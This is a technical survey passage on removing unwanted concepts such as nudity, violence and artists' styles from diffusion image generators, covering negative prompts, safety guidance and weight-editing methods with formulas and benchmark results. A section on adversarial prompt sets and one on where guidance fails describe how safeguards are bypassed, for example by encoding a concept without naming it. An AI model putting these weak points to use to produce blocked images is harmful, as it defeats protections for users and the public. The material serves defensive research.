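Prompts that ask for something to be left out often backfire. Guo and Du (2025) note in *VSF* that asking for a scientist who isn't wearing glasses often produces one with glasses, sometimes more often than just asking for a scientist. Users got better results by naming the unwanted thing in a separate negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance.

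Replacing e(z) in the guidance formula with e(z,S), the noise prediction for the unwanted concept S, gives:

guided prediction = e(z,S) + s·(e(z,p) − e(z,S))

This simplifies to s·e(z,p) − (s − 1)·e(z,S). The program subtracts the prediction for the unwanted concept instead of the prediction for an empty prompt, which takes no extra computing time.

The subtraction has the same strength at every step and for every number in the latent, whether or not the picture contains anything like S.

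### When does a negative prompt take effect?

A negative prompt takes effect later than the ordinary prompt. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 2 in 30 steps and recorded which parts of the latent the cross-attention layers linked to each word. When "glasses" was in the ordinary prompt for a portrait, the layers linked it to the face within the first four steps. When it was in the negative prompt, this took until the eighth step. The model makes a separate prediction for each prompt and combines them only by subtraction, so it cannot link the negative prompt's word to a face until the ordinary prompt has produced one. Across ten pairs of prompts, the influence of the negative prompt peaked around step 5 for objects and levelled off around step 10 for adjectives such as "ugly".

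Ban and colleagues think that a negative prompt removes an object by cancelling it out. As the ordinary prediction builds up a potted plant, the negative prediction contains a similar plant in the same place, and subtracting it removes the plant from the image. In one failed attempt, the negative prompt didn't reach the right place until step 8, when the plant was almost complete.

Applying a negative prompt only at the start can create the unwanted object. In one example, the program used "glasses" as a negative prompt for just the first three steps, and the finished portrait had glasses, although the same portrait without a negative prompt had none. Ban and colleagues explain this by describing a tower against a plain sky. Subtracting a tower-shaped pattern from the sky leaves a tower-shaped pattern, which the model then tends to turn into a tower. Successive noise predictions are very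 similar, so this tendency continues after the program drops the negative prompt. If the negative prompt stays on, it keeps suppressing the tower.

The best time to apply a negative prompt was therefore the middle of the process. Removing an object took about ten steps when the negative prompt started at step 1, but only about four when it started at step 6. After step 11, removal no longer worked. The team then tried to remove everyday objects from pictures based on thousands of captions. With the negative prompt on throughout, the object disappeared in 63% of cases according to GPT-4V, a vision-language model, and in 80% according to human judges. With it on only from step 5 to step 15, those rates fell to 54% and 65%, but the rest of the picture usually stayed closer to the original. (The paper's caption swaps the two methods, but its ratios fit only this order.)

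### Fast models

Models that finish an image in a handful of steps leave little time for such corrections, and most of them also run without classifier-free guidance. Guidance needs two predictions per step, so *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (2022) introduced a way to train a faster "student" model to imitate the original's guided output. According to Guo and Du, fast models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and SDXL-Lightning normally run with guidance off. This corresponds to s = 1, where the two copies of e(z,S) in the formula cancel out and leave only e(z,p), so the negative prompt has no effect.

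Switching guidance back on doesn't solve the problem. In *Normalized Attention Guidance*, Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) explain that the formula works only if the two predictions describe roughly the same picture. Small steps keep the predictions close, but in a fast model they diverge after a single step, and exaggerating the difference severely distorts the image. When Guo and Du turned guidance on for Large Turbo in a four-step run with "lake" as the negative prompt, the lake stayed and the trees became heavily oversaturated.

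Researchers have since moved the subtraction into the attention layers. *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (2024) introduced the first such method, NASA. It calculates the attention output for each prompt and subtracts a fraction of the negative one from the positive one. Chen and colleagues also exaggerate the difference between the two outputs, but cap the size of the result and blend it with the positive output to keep the image stable. Guo and Du's method, Value Sign Flip, puts the tokens of both prompts into one attention calculation and reverses the sign of the negative tokens' values:

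softmax(Q(K⁺ ⊕ K⁻)ᵀ/√d)·(V⁺ ⊕ −αV⁻)

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative prompts, ⊕ joins their tokens into one list, and α sets the strength. The keys keep their sign, so the layers still match the negative prompt's tokens to the parts of the image that resemble the unwanted thing. Those parts receive the opposite of what the tokens would normally contribute, and the correction is strongest where the resemblance is greatest.

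Guo and Du tested these methods on 200 pairs of prompts, most of which ask for an object without an essential part, such as a bicycle without wheels. A vision-language model judged whether the part was missing:

| Method | Unwanted part missing |
|---|---|
| Fast model, no negative prompt | 20% |
| Chen and colleagues' method, default and stronger settings | 22% and 32% |
| NASA | 38% |
| Value Sign Flip, gentler and stronger settings | 42% and 55% |
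| Ordinary negative prompt, 28 steps | 30% |

The last row is a weak result for the standard method on a slower model, though the task was deliberately difficult. In *PP-CFG*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) found even lower rates when the prompt asked for an everyday object and the negative prompt named the same object. The full 50-step version of Wan, a video model, left the object out in only 8.6% of cases, compared with 2.2% when the negative prompt only described poor quality. A four-step version that they trained to accept negative prompts left it out in 21.2%. Wan isn't Stable Diffusion, and these were not safety tests, but someone who wants forbidden content may well name it in the prompt, which creates the same conflict with the negative prompt.

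### Safe Latent Diffusion

*Safe Latent Diffusion* gives two reasons against using negative prompts as a safeguard. They change pictures a great deal, and users need them for other purposes. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the method that the paper introduces, keeps ordinary guidance and adds a third noise prediction at each step, for a text S that lists the unwanted concepts:

guided prediction = e(z) + s·(e(z,p) − e(z) − γ)

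γ = μ·(e(z,S) − e(z))

- S consists of 20 words and phrases, from hate and violence to drug use and weapons. Content policies such as the one for DALL-E inspired the list, and an operator can edit it.
- γ is the safety term, which points from the neutral prediction towards the unwanted content. The minus sign in the first formula turns it into a push away from that content.
- μ is a weight between 0 and 1, which the program calculates separately for each of the 16,384 numbers in the latent.

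The weight makes SLD selective. The program compares the prediction for the prompt with the prediction for the unwanted concepts:

μ = min(1, |φ|) if e(z,p) − e(z,S) < λ, and otherwise 0

φ = s_S·(e(z,p) − e(z,S))

Here λ is the threshold and s_S is the safety scale. If the difference reaches the threshold, the program leaves that number alone. Otherwise, it multiplies the difference by the safety scale, drops the sign and caps the result at 1. Because the scale is so large, μ works almost like a switch. With a scale of 1,000, a difference of 0.001 in either direction gives full weight.

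*Safe Latent Diffusion* prints the formula with max(1, |φ|) instead of the min(1, |φ|) used here. This must be a mistake, because according to its text, the program clips the factor, and larger scales set more values to 1. Yu and Moon, who compared their own method with SLD, write the rule with min and describe the factor as clipped to 1.

Two refinements control how the steering develops over time. During a warm-up of several steps, the program calculates the safety term but doesn't apply it, so that the overall composition can form first. This fits Ban and colleagues' later finding that early negative prompts distort the layout. The second refinement is momentum, a running average of past safety terms that strengthens the push where it keeps going in the same direction:

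γₜ = μ·(e(z,S) − e(z)) + s_m·νₜ

νₜ₊₁ = β·νₜ + (1 − β)·γₜ

The momentum ν starts at zero and builds up even during the warm-up. The momentum scale s_m sets how much of it the program adds to γ, and β sets how slowly it changes. If the first part of γ stays the same from step to step, γ approaches that part divided by (1 − s_m), so with s_m = 0.5, momentum eventually doubles γ.

Schramowski and colleagues propose four settings, for a process of about 50 steps:

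| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale s_S | Threshold λ | Momentum scale s_m | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The Weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries, and it may leave nudity in oil paintings. Medium tends to put a nude figure in something like a bikini, while Strong and Max add progressively more clothing. The paper recommends combining Max with the image filter for sensitive uses.

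### The two methods on the same numbers

Take the earlier example of one number in the latent, with e(z) = 0.10, e(z,p) = 0.30 and s = 7.5. The table shows what happens with two different predictions for the unwanted concept, using a safety scale of 1,000 and a threshold of 0.01, without warm-up or momentum:

| | e(z,S) = 0.25 | e(z,S) = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Negative prompt | 0.625 | 0.17 |
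| SLD | 1.60 | −0.05 |

The negative prompt changes the result a lot in both columns, giving 0.25 + 7.5 × 0.05 = 0.625 in the first and 0.32 + 7.5 × (−0.02) = 0.17 in the second.

For SLD, the first difference is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, which is above the threshold, so μ is 0 and the result stays at 1.60. The second difference is 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02, which is below the threshold. Multiplying it by the safety scale gives −20, the cap sets μ to 1, and γ is 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22. The result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.22) = −0.05. With max instead of min, μ would be 20 and the result would be −31.4, far outside any useful range.

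SLD can also fail when the prompt pushes a number in the same direction as the unwanted concept, but further. In the first column, both raise the number from 0.10, but the prompt overshoots the concept by more than the threshold, so SLD does nothing. Under Max, which has a threshold of 1.0, the result would be 0.475. This may help explain why the gentler settings do so badly against prompts that push hard towards nudity.

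The rule also depends on the sign of the numbers, which has nothing to do with safety. If every prediction in the second column changed sign, the difference would be +0.02 and SLD would leave the number unchanged, although the predictions for the prompt and the concept would be just as close as before. SLD can also steer where it isn't needed. If the prompt moved the number to −0.30 and the concept moved it to 0.25, they would be pulling in opposite directions, but the difference of −0.55 would still switch the safety term on at full weight. Yu and Moon criticise this behaviour and found that stronger settings spread the steering across the whole picture instead of concentrating it on the unsafe parts.

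The Max setting is close to a negative prompt. Because μ is 1 almost everywhere, its formula before momentum is added becomes e(z) + s·(e(z,p) − e(z,S)), which differs from the negative prompt's formula only in the first term. *Safe Latent Diffusion* notes that the two often behave similarly.

### Results on I2P

Schramowski and colleagues tested both methods on I2P. The figures are percentages of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged:

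| Category | No protection | Negative prompt | SLD Weak | SLD Medium | SLD Strong | SLD Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 18 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Harassment | 34 | 16 | 24 | 17 | 13 | 9 |
| Violence | 43 | 24 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 16 | 27 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Sexual | 35 | 12 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Shocking | 52 | 28 | 41 | 30 | 20 | 13 |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 14 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
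| Overall | 39 | 18 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 9 |

Guidance helped in every category. A simple negative prompt cut the overall rate by more than half and did about as well as SLD Medium, so the paper's statement that negative prompts work less well than SLD holds only for Strong and Max. The better argument for SLD is that it changes the picture less for a given level of safety. In Yu and Moon's tests, a negative prompt and SLD Strong altered the I2P images equally (LPIPS of 0.45 for both), but the detectors flagged 15% of images with the negative prompt and 12% with SLD Strong.

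The remaining failures were concentrated on particular prompts. Schramowski and colleagues estimated how bad the worst batch would be if a user tried 25 I2P prompts. Without protection, 96% of the images in that batch would be inappropriate on average. The figure was still 72% with the Strong setting and 60% with Max, though Q16's false alarms inflate these numbers.

They also tested whether SLD corrects a bias in the training data. They gave Stable Diffusion the same short, neutral prompt for 50 countries, changing only the country. On average, 35% of the pictures showed nudity, but for Japan over 75% did. SLD Strong reduced the average to 9% and Japan's share to 12%. Countries whose pictures showed more nudity without SLD still tended to show more with it, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

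### What SLD does to ordinary pictures

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, safety guidance made pictures generated from everyday captions somewhat less like real photographs, but barely changed how well they matched the text. The FID, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, rose from 14.4 without protection to 15.8, 16.9, 18.3 and 18.8 for the four settings.

The team also showed people pairs of images made from harmless prompts, one with SLD and one without. Depending on the setting, people rated the SLD image as equal or better in 62% to 64% of judgments on quality and 59% to 61% on matching the text. The team interpreted this as a slight preference for SLD. But these percentages include ties, so on their own they show only that people preferred the image without SLD in a little over a third of judgments on quality and about 40% on matching the text.

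Yu and Moon found a much larger loss of image quality with the strongest setting, Max. In their tests, the FID rose from 19.4 without protection to 33.9 with Max, compared with 24.7 for a negative prompt.

### Adapting the strength to the prompt

SLD uses the same settings for every prompt. Yu and Moon found that the Medium setting was enough for some prompts, while others still produced unsafe images under Max. Their method, SP-Guard, first estimates how risky the prompt is. It calculates a direction for the prompt and for each unwanted concept by subtracting the noise prediction without any text from the prediction with that text. It then measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's direction and each concept's. The risk score is the average similarity over the first 10 of 50 steps, for whichever concept matches best.

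From then on, the program steers in proportion to this score, and not at all if the score is zero or negative. It steers only the 10% of numbers in the latent where the unwanted concept has the largest effect, and somewhat harder where the two directions align, whether they point the same way or opposite ways. An additional factor starts at 4 to make the early steering strong, then drops to 1 to avoid damaging the details. The combined weight can therefore rise well above SLD's limit of 1.

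On I2P, the detectors flagged 11% of SP-Guard's images, a rate between those of SLD Strong and SLD Max. SP-Guard's FID was only 20.8, and its images stayed much closer to the originals than SLD Max's, with an LPIPS of 0.39 against 0.56. SP-Guard therefore improved on SLD Max mostly by better preserving the original images.

*SafeCFG* (Pan, Zha and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network to decide when guidance should steer away from the prompt. The network reads the prompt's text embedding and produces a replacement for the empty prompt, while the image model stays unchanged. For harmless prompts, it learns a replacement that gives the same noise prediction as the empty prompt, so guidance works as usual. For harmful prompts, the target prediction is 2·e(z,p) − e(z). If e(z) = 0.10 and e(z,p) = 0.30, the target is 0.50, and guidance gives 0.50 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.50) = −1.00 instead of 1.60.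 This pushes the image away from the harmful prompt without needing a list of unwanted concepts at generation time.

Ordinary guidance amplifies whatever the prompt describes, including nudity, whereas SafeCFG makes nudity less likely as the guidance scale rises. On Pan and colleagues' nudity prompts, NudeNet flagged 11% of images with no extra guidance and 61% at a scale of 7.5. With SafeCFG, the same increase in scale reduced the rate from 11% to 4%. SLD Max reached 6%, but its FID (lower is better) was 21.0, against 14.6 for SafeCFG and 14.2 for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. SafeCFG also cut the nudity rate from 36% to 2% on version 2.1 and from 41% to 1% on SDXL.

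These results may be too favourable, because Pan and colleagues took some of the training prompts from I2P, which they also used for the safety test. SafeCFG is also harder to extend than SLD, because adding a concept requires examples of harmful and harmless prompts and another round of training, whereas an operator can add one to SLD by typing a word.

### Steering towards a safe alternative

The most recent of these methods, EBSG, appeared in November 2026. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* argues that a single text for all unwanted content gives too vague a direction, because blood and weapons look nothing alike. EBSG divides each broad concept into families, such as nudity, explicit acts and suggestive poses for sexual content. Each family has unsafe keywords, example pictures and safe counterparts, such as "clothed person" for "naked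 body".

At each step, EBSG makes three decisions:

1. When: the program compares the directions of the prompt and the broad concept, much as SP-Guard does. Once their similarity passes a threshold, steering stays on until the end.
2. Where: the cross-attention layers show which parts of the latent match each family's keywords or example pictures. The program assigns each location to the family that matches best.
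3. How: the program pushes each location away from its family's unsafe description and towards the safe one.

The correction added to the ordinary guided prediction is

s_h·Σ M_f·(e(z,safe_f) − e(z,unsafe_f))

where f stands for a family, M_f is the map of its locations and s_h is the strength. A negative prompt or SLD only tells the model what to avoid. EBSG also gives it something to draw instead.

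The developers tested each part of EBSG on 60 especially hard I2P prompts from each category. A vision-language model judged 74% of the EBSG images safe, compared with 35% for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 40% for SLD Max. Steering at every step, without first checking whether it was needed, lowered EBSG's figure to 64%, and merging the families into one concept lowered it to 68%. The example pictures helped most with self-harm, where 58% of images were judged safe with them and 35% without.

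EBSG can also suppress all seven I2P categories at once with almost no loss, at 73%. It also works on Stable Diffusion 3, where it raised the share of safe images from 41% to 65% on I2P prompts and from 26% to 51% on prompts that hide harmful content behind metaphors. But someone still has to assemble the examples for each new concept and adjust the settings.

### Adversarial prompts

Guidance does much worse against prompts designed to defeat safeguards. Yu and Moon tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three adversarial sets as well as I2P. The figures are percentages of images flagged as unsafe, averaged over their four detectors:

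| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25 | 79 | 67 | 27 |
| Negative prompt | 15 | 73 | 57 | 20 |
| SLD Medium | 15 | 68 | 60 | 19 |
| SLD Strong | 12 | 53 | 52 | 16 |
| SLD Max | 10 | 34 | 42 | 13 |
| SP-Guard | 11 | 25 | 49 | 15 |

A negative prompt prevented about four in ten of the unsafe images on I2P and fewer than one in ten on Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts carry a concept in their embeddings without naming it. SLD Max was the safest method on every prompt set except Ring-A-Bell, where SP-Guard did better, but both still let through more than 40% on MMA-Diffusion.

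The developers of EBSG tested nudity prompts from the same three sets and from P4D. They included SAFREE, which removes the unsafe part of the prompt's text embedding before generation. The percentages here cover only fully explicit images:

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 33 | 51 | 64 | 74 |
| SLD Weak | 31 | 73 | 73 | 74 |
| SLD Medium | 17 | 61 | 67 | 67 |
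| SLD Max | 6 | 32 | 46 | 26 |
| SAFREE | 5 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| EBSG | 1 | 3 | 15 | 3 |

EBSG did best on all four sets. However, the EBSG paper counts partly revealing pictures as safe, so these figures understate how much nudity remained. The tests also used fixed lists of prompts, which are easier to withstand than prompts found by searching for ways past EBSG.

On Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, SLD Weak produced more explicit images than no protection. Yu and Moon found a small improvement with the same setting, so differences between the tests may explain the increase. Neither result suggests that SLD Weak offers meaningful protection against adversarial prompts.

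### Where guidance fails

All these methods rely on the model's own predictions to detect the unwanted concept. SLD can steer away from violence only if the prediction for its list of words resembles the violence forming in the picture. If a scene is harmful because of what it implies, or if the prompt reaches the same content by an unusual route, that prediction may not match the picture, and the correction can fail to remove the harmful content. EBSG's example pictures reduce this problem but don't remove it. In the test on difficult I2P prompts, 98% of its images were safe in the sexual category, but only 47% were for illegal activity.

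Stronger steering can make up for poor recognition, but it also changes more of the picture. Yu and Moon found that SLD Max sometimes produced an image that looked quite different from the original but was just as unsafe. On Ring-A-Bell, 11% of SLD Max's images had no recognisable connection to the prompt, compared with 4% without protection and 1% with EBSG.

Even methods that leave most harmless pictures intact can affect related concepts. When Pan and colleagues used SafeCFG to remove harmful content and the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso, pictures in other artists' styles changed about twice as much as with SLD Medium (an LPIPS of 0.34 against 0.18).

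## How does fine-tuning remove a concept from the model?

Concept removal changes the model's weights, unlike negative prompts and safety guidance. Developers briefly train or edit a finished model, then release it as an ordinary model file that needs no extra computation to generate an image. Five methods from 2023 shaped this field, and papers in 2026 still compared new methods with some of them.

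### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues called their method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs no pictures, only a short text that names the concept, such as "nudity" or an artist's name. The program starts with two identical copies of the model. One stays frozen and acts as the teacher. The other is the copy that the developers will release, and each of 1,000 training steps changes it slightly:

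1. The copy in training starts generating an image from the concept's name and stops partway. This gives an unfinished latent z.
2. The teacher makes two noise predictions for z, one with the concept's name, c, and one without a prompt.
3. The program combines the two into a target.
4. The program adjusts the copy in training so that its own prediction for the concept's name comes closer to the target.

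The target is

e(z) − η·(e(z,c) − e(z))

where η sets the strength of the removal. This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a negative scale. Take e(z) = 0.10 and e(z,c) = 0.30, so that the concept makes a difference of 0.20. At η = 1 the target is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, and at η = 3 it is 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50. A model that merely ignored the concept's name would predict 0.10, so ESD trains the model to move away from the concept when it meets the name.

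Ordinary guidance then amplifies the effect. At η = 1, if the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.10, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.10 + 7.5 × (−0.10 − 0.10) = −1.40. The original model would have given 1.60.

The target comes from a goal about probabilities:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c|x)^η

P(x) is the probability that the model generates the image x, and P(c|x) is the probability that x shows the concept. At η = 1, an image with a 90% chance of showing the concept becomes 90 times less likely relative to one with a 1% chance. Bayes' rule turns this goal into a difference between noise predictions, as it does for classifier-free guidance.

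### Which layers should change?

ESD has two versions. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u fine-tunes the U-Net's other layers, which help draw a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it.

ESD-x is suited to removing styles that prompts mention by name. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to remove Van Gogh's style, the style disappeared from images whose prompts contained his name, and other artists' styles hardly changed. Removing his style with ESD-u also made other artists' styles somewhat less distinctive.

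ESD-u suits the removal of nudity because many prompts produce nudity without mentioning it. In the sexual category of I2P, Q16 or NudeNet flagged 35% of the original model's images. At η = 3, ESD-x lowered that to 23% and ESD-u to 12%.

The effect of ESD-x extends beyond the exact words used in training. Researchers removed the Eiffel Tower five times, each time using a different description that omitted its name, such as "A famous landmark of Paris". When asked for the Eiffel Tower by name, the original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average.

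### What ESD removes and what it damages

With ESD-u at η = 1, the number of images with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts fell from 796 to 134, a drop of 83%. Version 2.0 produced more than three times as many such images as ESD-u. Image quality for everyday scenes did not decline at this strength. The FID was 13.7, compared with 14.5 for the original model, though it worsened to 17.3 at η = 3.

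Removing nudity did less about other kinds of unwanted content. Gandikota and colleagues also trained a model to remove the whole list of concepts that SLD uses. The figures are percentages of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged:

| I2P category | No protection | "Nudity" removed, η = 1 | "Nudity" removed, η = 10 | Whole list removed, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 25 | 13 | 17 |
| Harassment | 34 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
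| Violence | 43 | 37 | 26 | 24 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 32 | 18 | 22 |
| Sexual | 35 | 16 | 8 | 17 |
| Shocking | 52 | 41 | 27 | 16 |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 29 | 16 | 22 |

A single training run on the list therefore covered violence and self-harm much better than removing "nudity" at the same strength, and did almost as well on sexual images. The low figures at η = 10 are harder to interpret, because that setting also damages ordinary pictures:

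| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Accuracy here is the share of pictures in which an image classifier recognises the object named in the prompt. Raising η from 1 to 10 reduces the remaining nudity from 17% of the original amount to 8%, but makes the loss of accuracy about five times as large.

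Removing an object did more harm to other objects than removing nudity did. The team made ten models, each without one of ten easily recognised objects, and generated 500 images of every object with each model. On average, accuracy on the removed object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, while accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. The averages hide large differences:

| Removed object | Its accuracy before | Its accuracy after | Other objects before | Other objects after |
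|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 75.8% | 49.4% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 77.4% | 51.5% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 23.8% | 76.0% | 65.4% |
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 78.7% | 71.6% |

ESD removed French horns almost completely, but accuracy on other objects fell by a third. It mostly failed to remove churches. Sometimes it removed only a distinctive feature, such as the crosses on churches or the ribs of parachutes, and left the rest of the object.

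In a test of artistic style removal, 13 people looked at five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another image was by the same artist. Real works scored 3.85 on average. Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21, slightly more than real works by a similar artist (3.16). With the style removed, the score fell to 1.12 for ESD-x, compared with 2.00 for SLD and 2.22 for a negative prompt. ESD-x also interfered least with other styles. When a different artist's style had been removed, imitations scored 2.92 for ESD-x, 2.50 for SLD and 2.44 for a negative prompt. The study was small and covered five artists or series, but the gap between 1.12 and 2.00 was much larger than the margins of error.

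### Training towards a substitute

ESD specifies only what the model should avoid. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concept Ablation, a method in which the developer also chooses a substitute, called an anchor concept. The substitute is usually a broader category. A prompt for Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity, should produce some other cat, and a prompt for a Van Gogh should produce a painting in no particular style.

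To remove Grumpy Cat, the team had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and generated 1,000 images from them. They then inserted "Grumpy" into each prompt and compared two ways of training the model. The first makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖e(z,a) − e(z,c)‖²

Here z is a noisy version of one of the cat pictures, a is the prompt about a cat and c is the same prompt about Grumpy Cat. Training keeps e(z,a) fixed and changes only e(z,c). If the predictions are 0.25 for the cat and 0.30 for Grumpy Cat, the target for e(z,c) is 0.25. ESD moves the prediction much further, since its target in the earlier example was −0.10.

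The second way is ordinary training on mismatched pairs, such as a picture of a random cat with a caption about Grumpy Cat. It took longer and was never clearly better, so the team used the first way for the rest of their experiments. Since "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", they also kept training the model on correctly captioned pictures of cats so that what it generated for "cat" would not drift.

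Concept Ablation removed a concept in about five minutes and barely affected everyday scenes, with FID rising from 16.4 to 17.0. It also worked on individual pictures the model had memorised from its training data. For eight prompts that tended to produce such pictures, the share of near-copies fell from 60% to 0.3%. But removing Van Gogh's style did not stop the model from painting *The Starry Night* when the prompt gave the title. The team had to remove the painting separately, and also saw slight damage to Monet's style.

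Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, approached the problem from research on continual learning, which tries to teach a network new tasks without destroying what it already knows. Their training loss has three parts:

‖ε − e(z_s,c)‖² + ‖ε − e(z_r,p)‖² + λ·Σ ½F_i·(θ_i − θ_i*)²

- The first part trains the model to draw substitute images when the prompt names the concept; z_s is a noisy substitute image and ε is the noise in it.
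- The second part is rehearsal. It trains the model on its own earlier pictures of other things, z_r, with their prompts, p.
- The third part penalises changes to important weights. θ_i is a weight, θ_i* is its original value, F_i measures how much the model's predictions depend on it, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

When Heng and Soh left out rehearsal in a test on a small image model, the FID for the classes they wanted to keep rose from 9 to 126, which means the images of those classes became much worse.

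Both teams first tried to make the model worse at the concept without specifying a replacement. Kumari and colleagues got increasingly noisy images and damage to related concepts. Heng and Soh used a small model that draws handwritten digits. It could still draw the digit they had tried to remove, while the other digits got worse. Heng and Soh then proved that, for a perfectly trained model, training on any different set of images lowers the probability of the original ones. A developer can therefore choose a substitute that makes sense to users.

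For prompts about Brad Pitt, they used pictures of "a middle aged man" as the substitute. They generated 1,000 images with each method and ran a celebrity detector on them:

| Method | Images without a face | Average probability that a face is Brad Pitt's |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10% | 0.61 |
| SLD Medium | 14% | 0.005 |
| ESD-x | 35% | 0.02 |
| Selective Amnesia | 6% | 0.08 |

ESD-x often produced images with no person in them. Selective Amnesia nearly always produced a person, but the detector was somewhat more likely to recognise Brad Pitt. SLD's very low score may be misleading, since Heng and Soh found its faces distorted.

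Selective Amnesia did less well on nudity, where the substitute was "a person wearing clothes". It produced less nudity than Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 but more than SLD or ESD-u. The prompts that still led to nudity mostly named art styles or figures associated with it. Training on four explicit words did not prevent nudity from these indirect prompts.

### Editing the attention layers

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs no training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new cross-attention weights directly, which takes less than a minute. *PIU* (2026), a paper on removing people's identities from a face generator, describes UCE as one of the standard references for such work.

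Each cross-attention layer has one matrix that turns the text embedding into keys and another that turns it into values. UCE replaces each old matrix, W_old, with the new matrix W that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ_E ‖W·c_i − W_old·c_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W·c_j − W_old·c_j‖²

- E is the list of concepts to remove. c_i is the embedding of one of them, and c_i* is the embedding of its substitute, such as "art" for an artist or an empty prompt for nudity.
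- P is the list of concepts to preserve, with embeddings c_j.

The first sum redirects the removed concepts, so that the layer responds to an artist's name as it used to respond to "art". The second keeps the response to the preserved concepts the same. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line through scattered points, and it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_E W_old·c_i*·c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old·c_j·c_jᵀ)·(Σ_E c_i·c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j·c_jᵀ)⁻¹

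An invented example with two-number embeddings shows where side effects come from. Let W_old be (2, 3), so that it multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 3, then adds the results. The aim is to redirect Van Gogh to "art" while preserving "art" and Monet:

| | Embedding | Old output | Goal | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | (1, 1) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Art | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
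| Monet | (0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The best possible W is (1, 2), and every output misses its goal by 1, so the removal is incomplete and both preserved concepts change. If the developer leaves Monet off the list, W becomes (2, 0). Van Gogh and "art" then reach their goals exactly, but Monet's output drops from 3 to 0. Real embeddings in version 1 have 768 numbers, which makes it much easier to meet all the goals at once, but the goals still conflict when concepts have similar embeddings.

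UCE did better than ESD-u on the same ten objects, removed one at a time. Accuracy on the removed object fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while accuracy on the others rose from 78.2% to 79.8%, even though the preservation list was empty.

UCE did worse on nudity, cutting the number of I2P images with nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. It changes only cross-attention and performed much like ESD-x, while altering ordinary pictures less than either version of ESD. The 64% is well below the 83% in ESD's own paper, even though both teams used I2P and NudeNet, so it is fairer to compare the 49% with the 64%, since both come from the UCE paper.

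UCE can remove many concepts at once, but removing too many makes the images worse. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues removed different numbers of artists from a list of 1,000 and preserved the rest. With 100 artists removed, the FID was 15.1, close to the original model's 14.5. With 500 removed, it was 72.4, and the images no longer matched their prompts well. The researchers suggest that the model needs a minimum number of artists to generate images reasonably well.

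*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also targets cross-attention, but it reduces the attention from the image to the concept's name. Its training loss is the sum of the squared attention weights on the concept's tokens across all parts of the image. The attention weights at each location add up to one, so lowering those on the name raises those on the other words in the prompt. The method needs a few pictures of the concept and can take as little as 30 seconds.

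Forget-Me-Not can recover one meaning of a word by removing another that dominates it. The prompt "a photo of a mango" consistently produced dogs, apparently because Mango is a popular name for pets. Zhang and colleagues say a negative prompt for dogs wouldn't solve this, because cats are also named Mango. After they removed the link between the prompt and pets, the model drew the fruit.

The evidence that the method removes concepts is weaker. To measure what remained, Zhang and colleagues searched for the embedding that best reproduced a set of pictures and compared it with the embedding of the concept's name. A lower similarity means more forgetting. The similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.68 for Van Gogh but only from 0.94 to 0.85 for Elon Musk, and the scale has no threshold for when a concept counts as removed. For nudity, the paper shows a few successful examples but no overall rate. They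 acknowledge that the method works less well on abstract concepts and may need manual tuning for each one.

### Choosing the substitute

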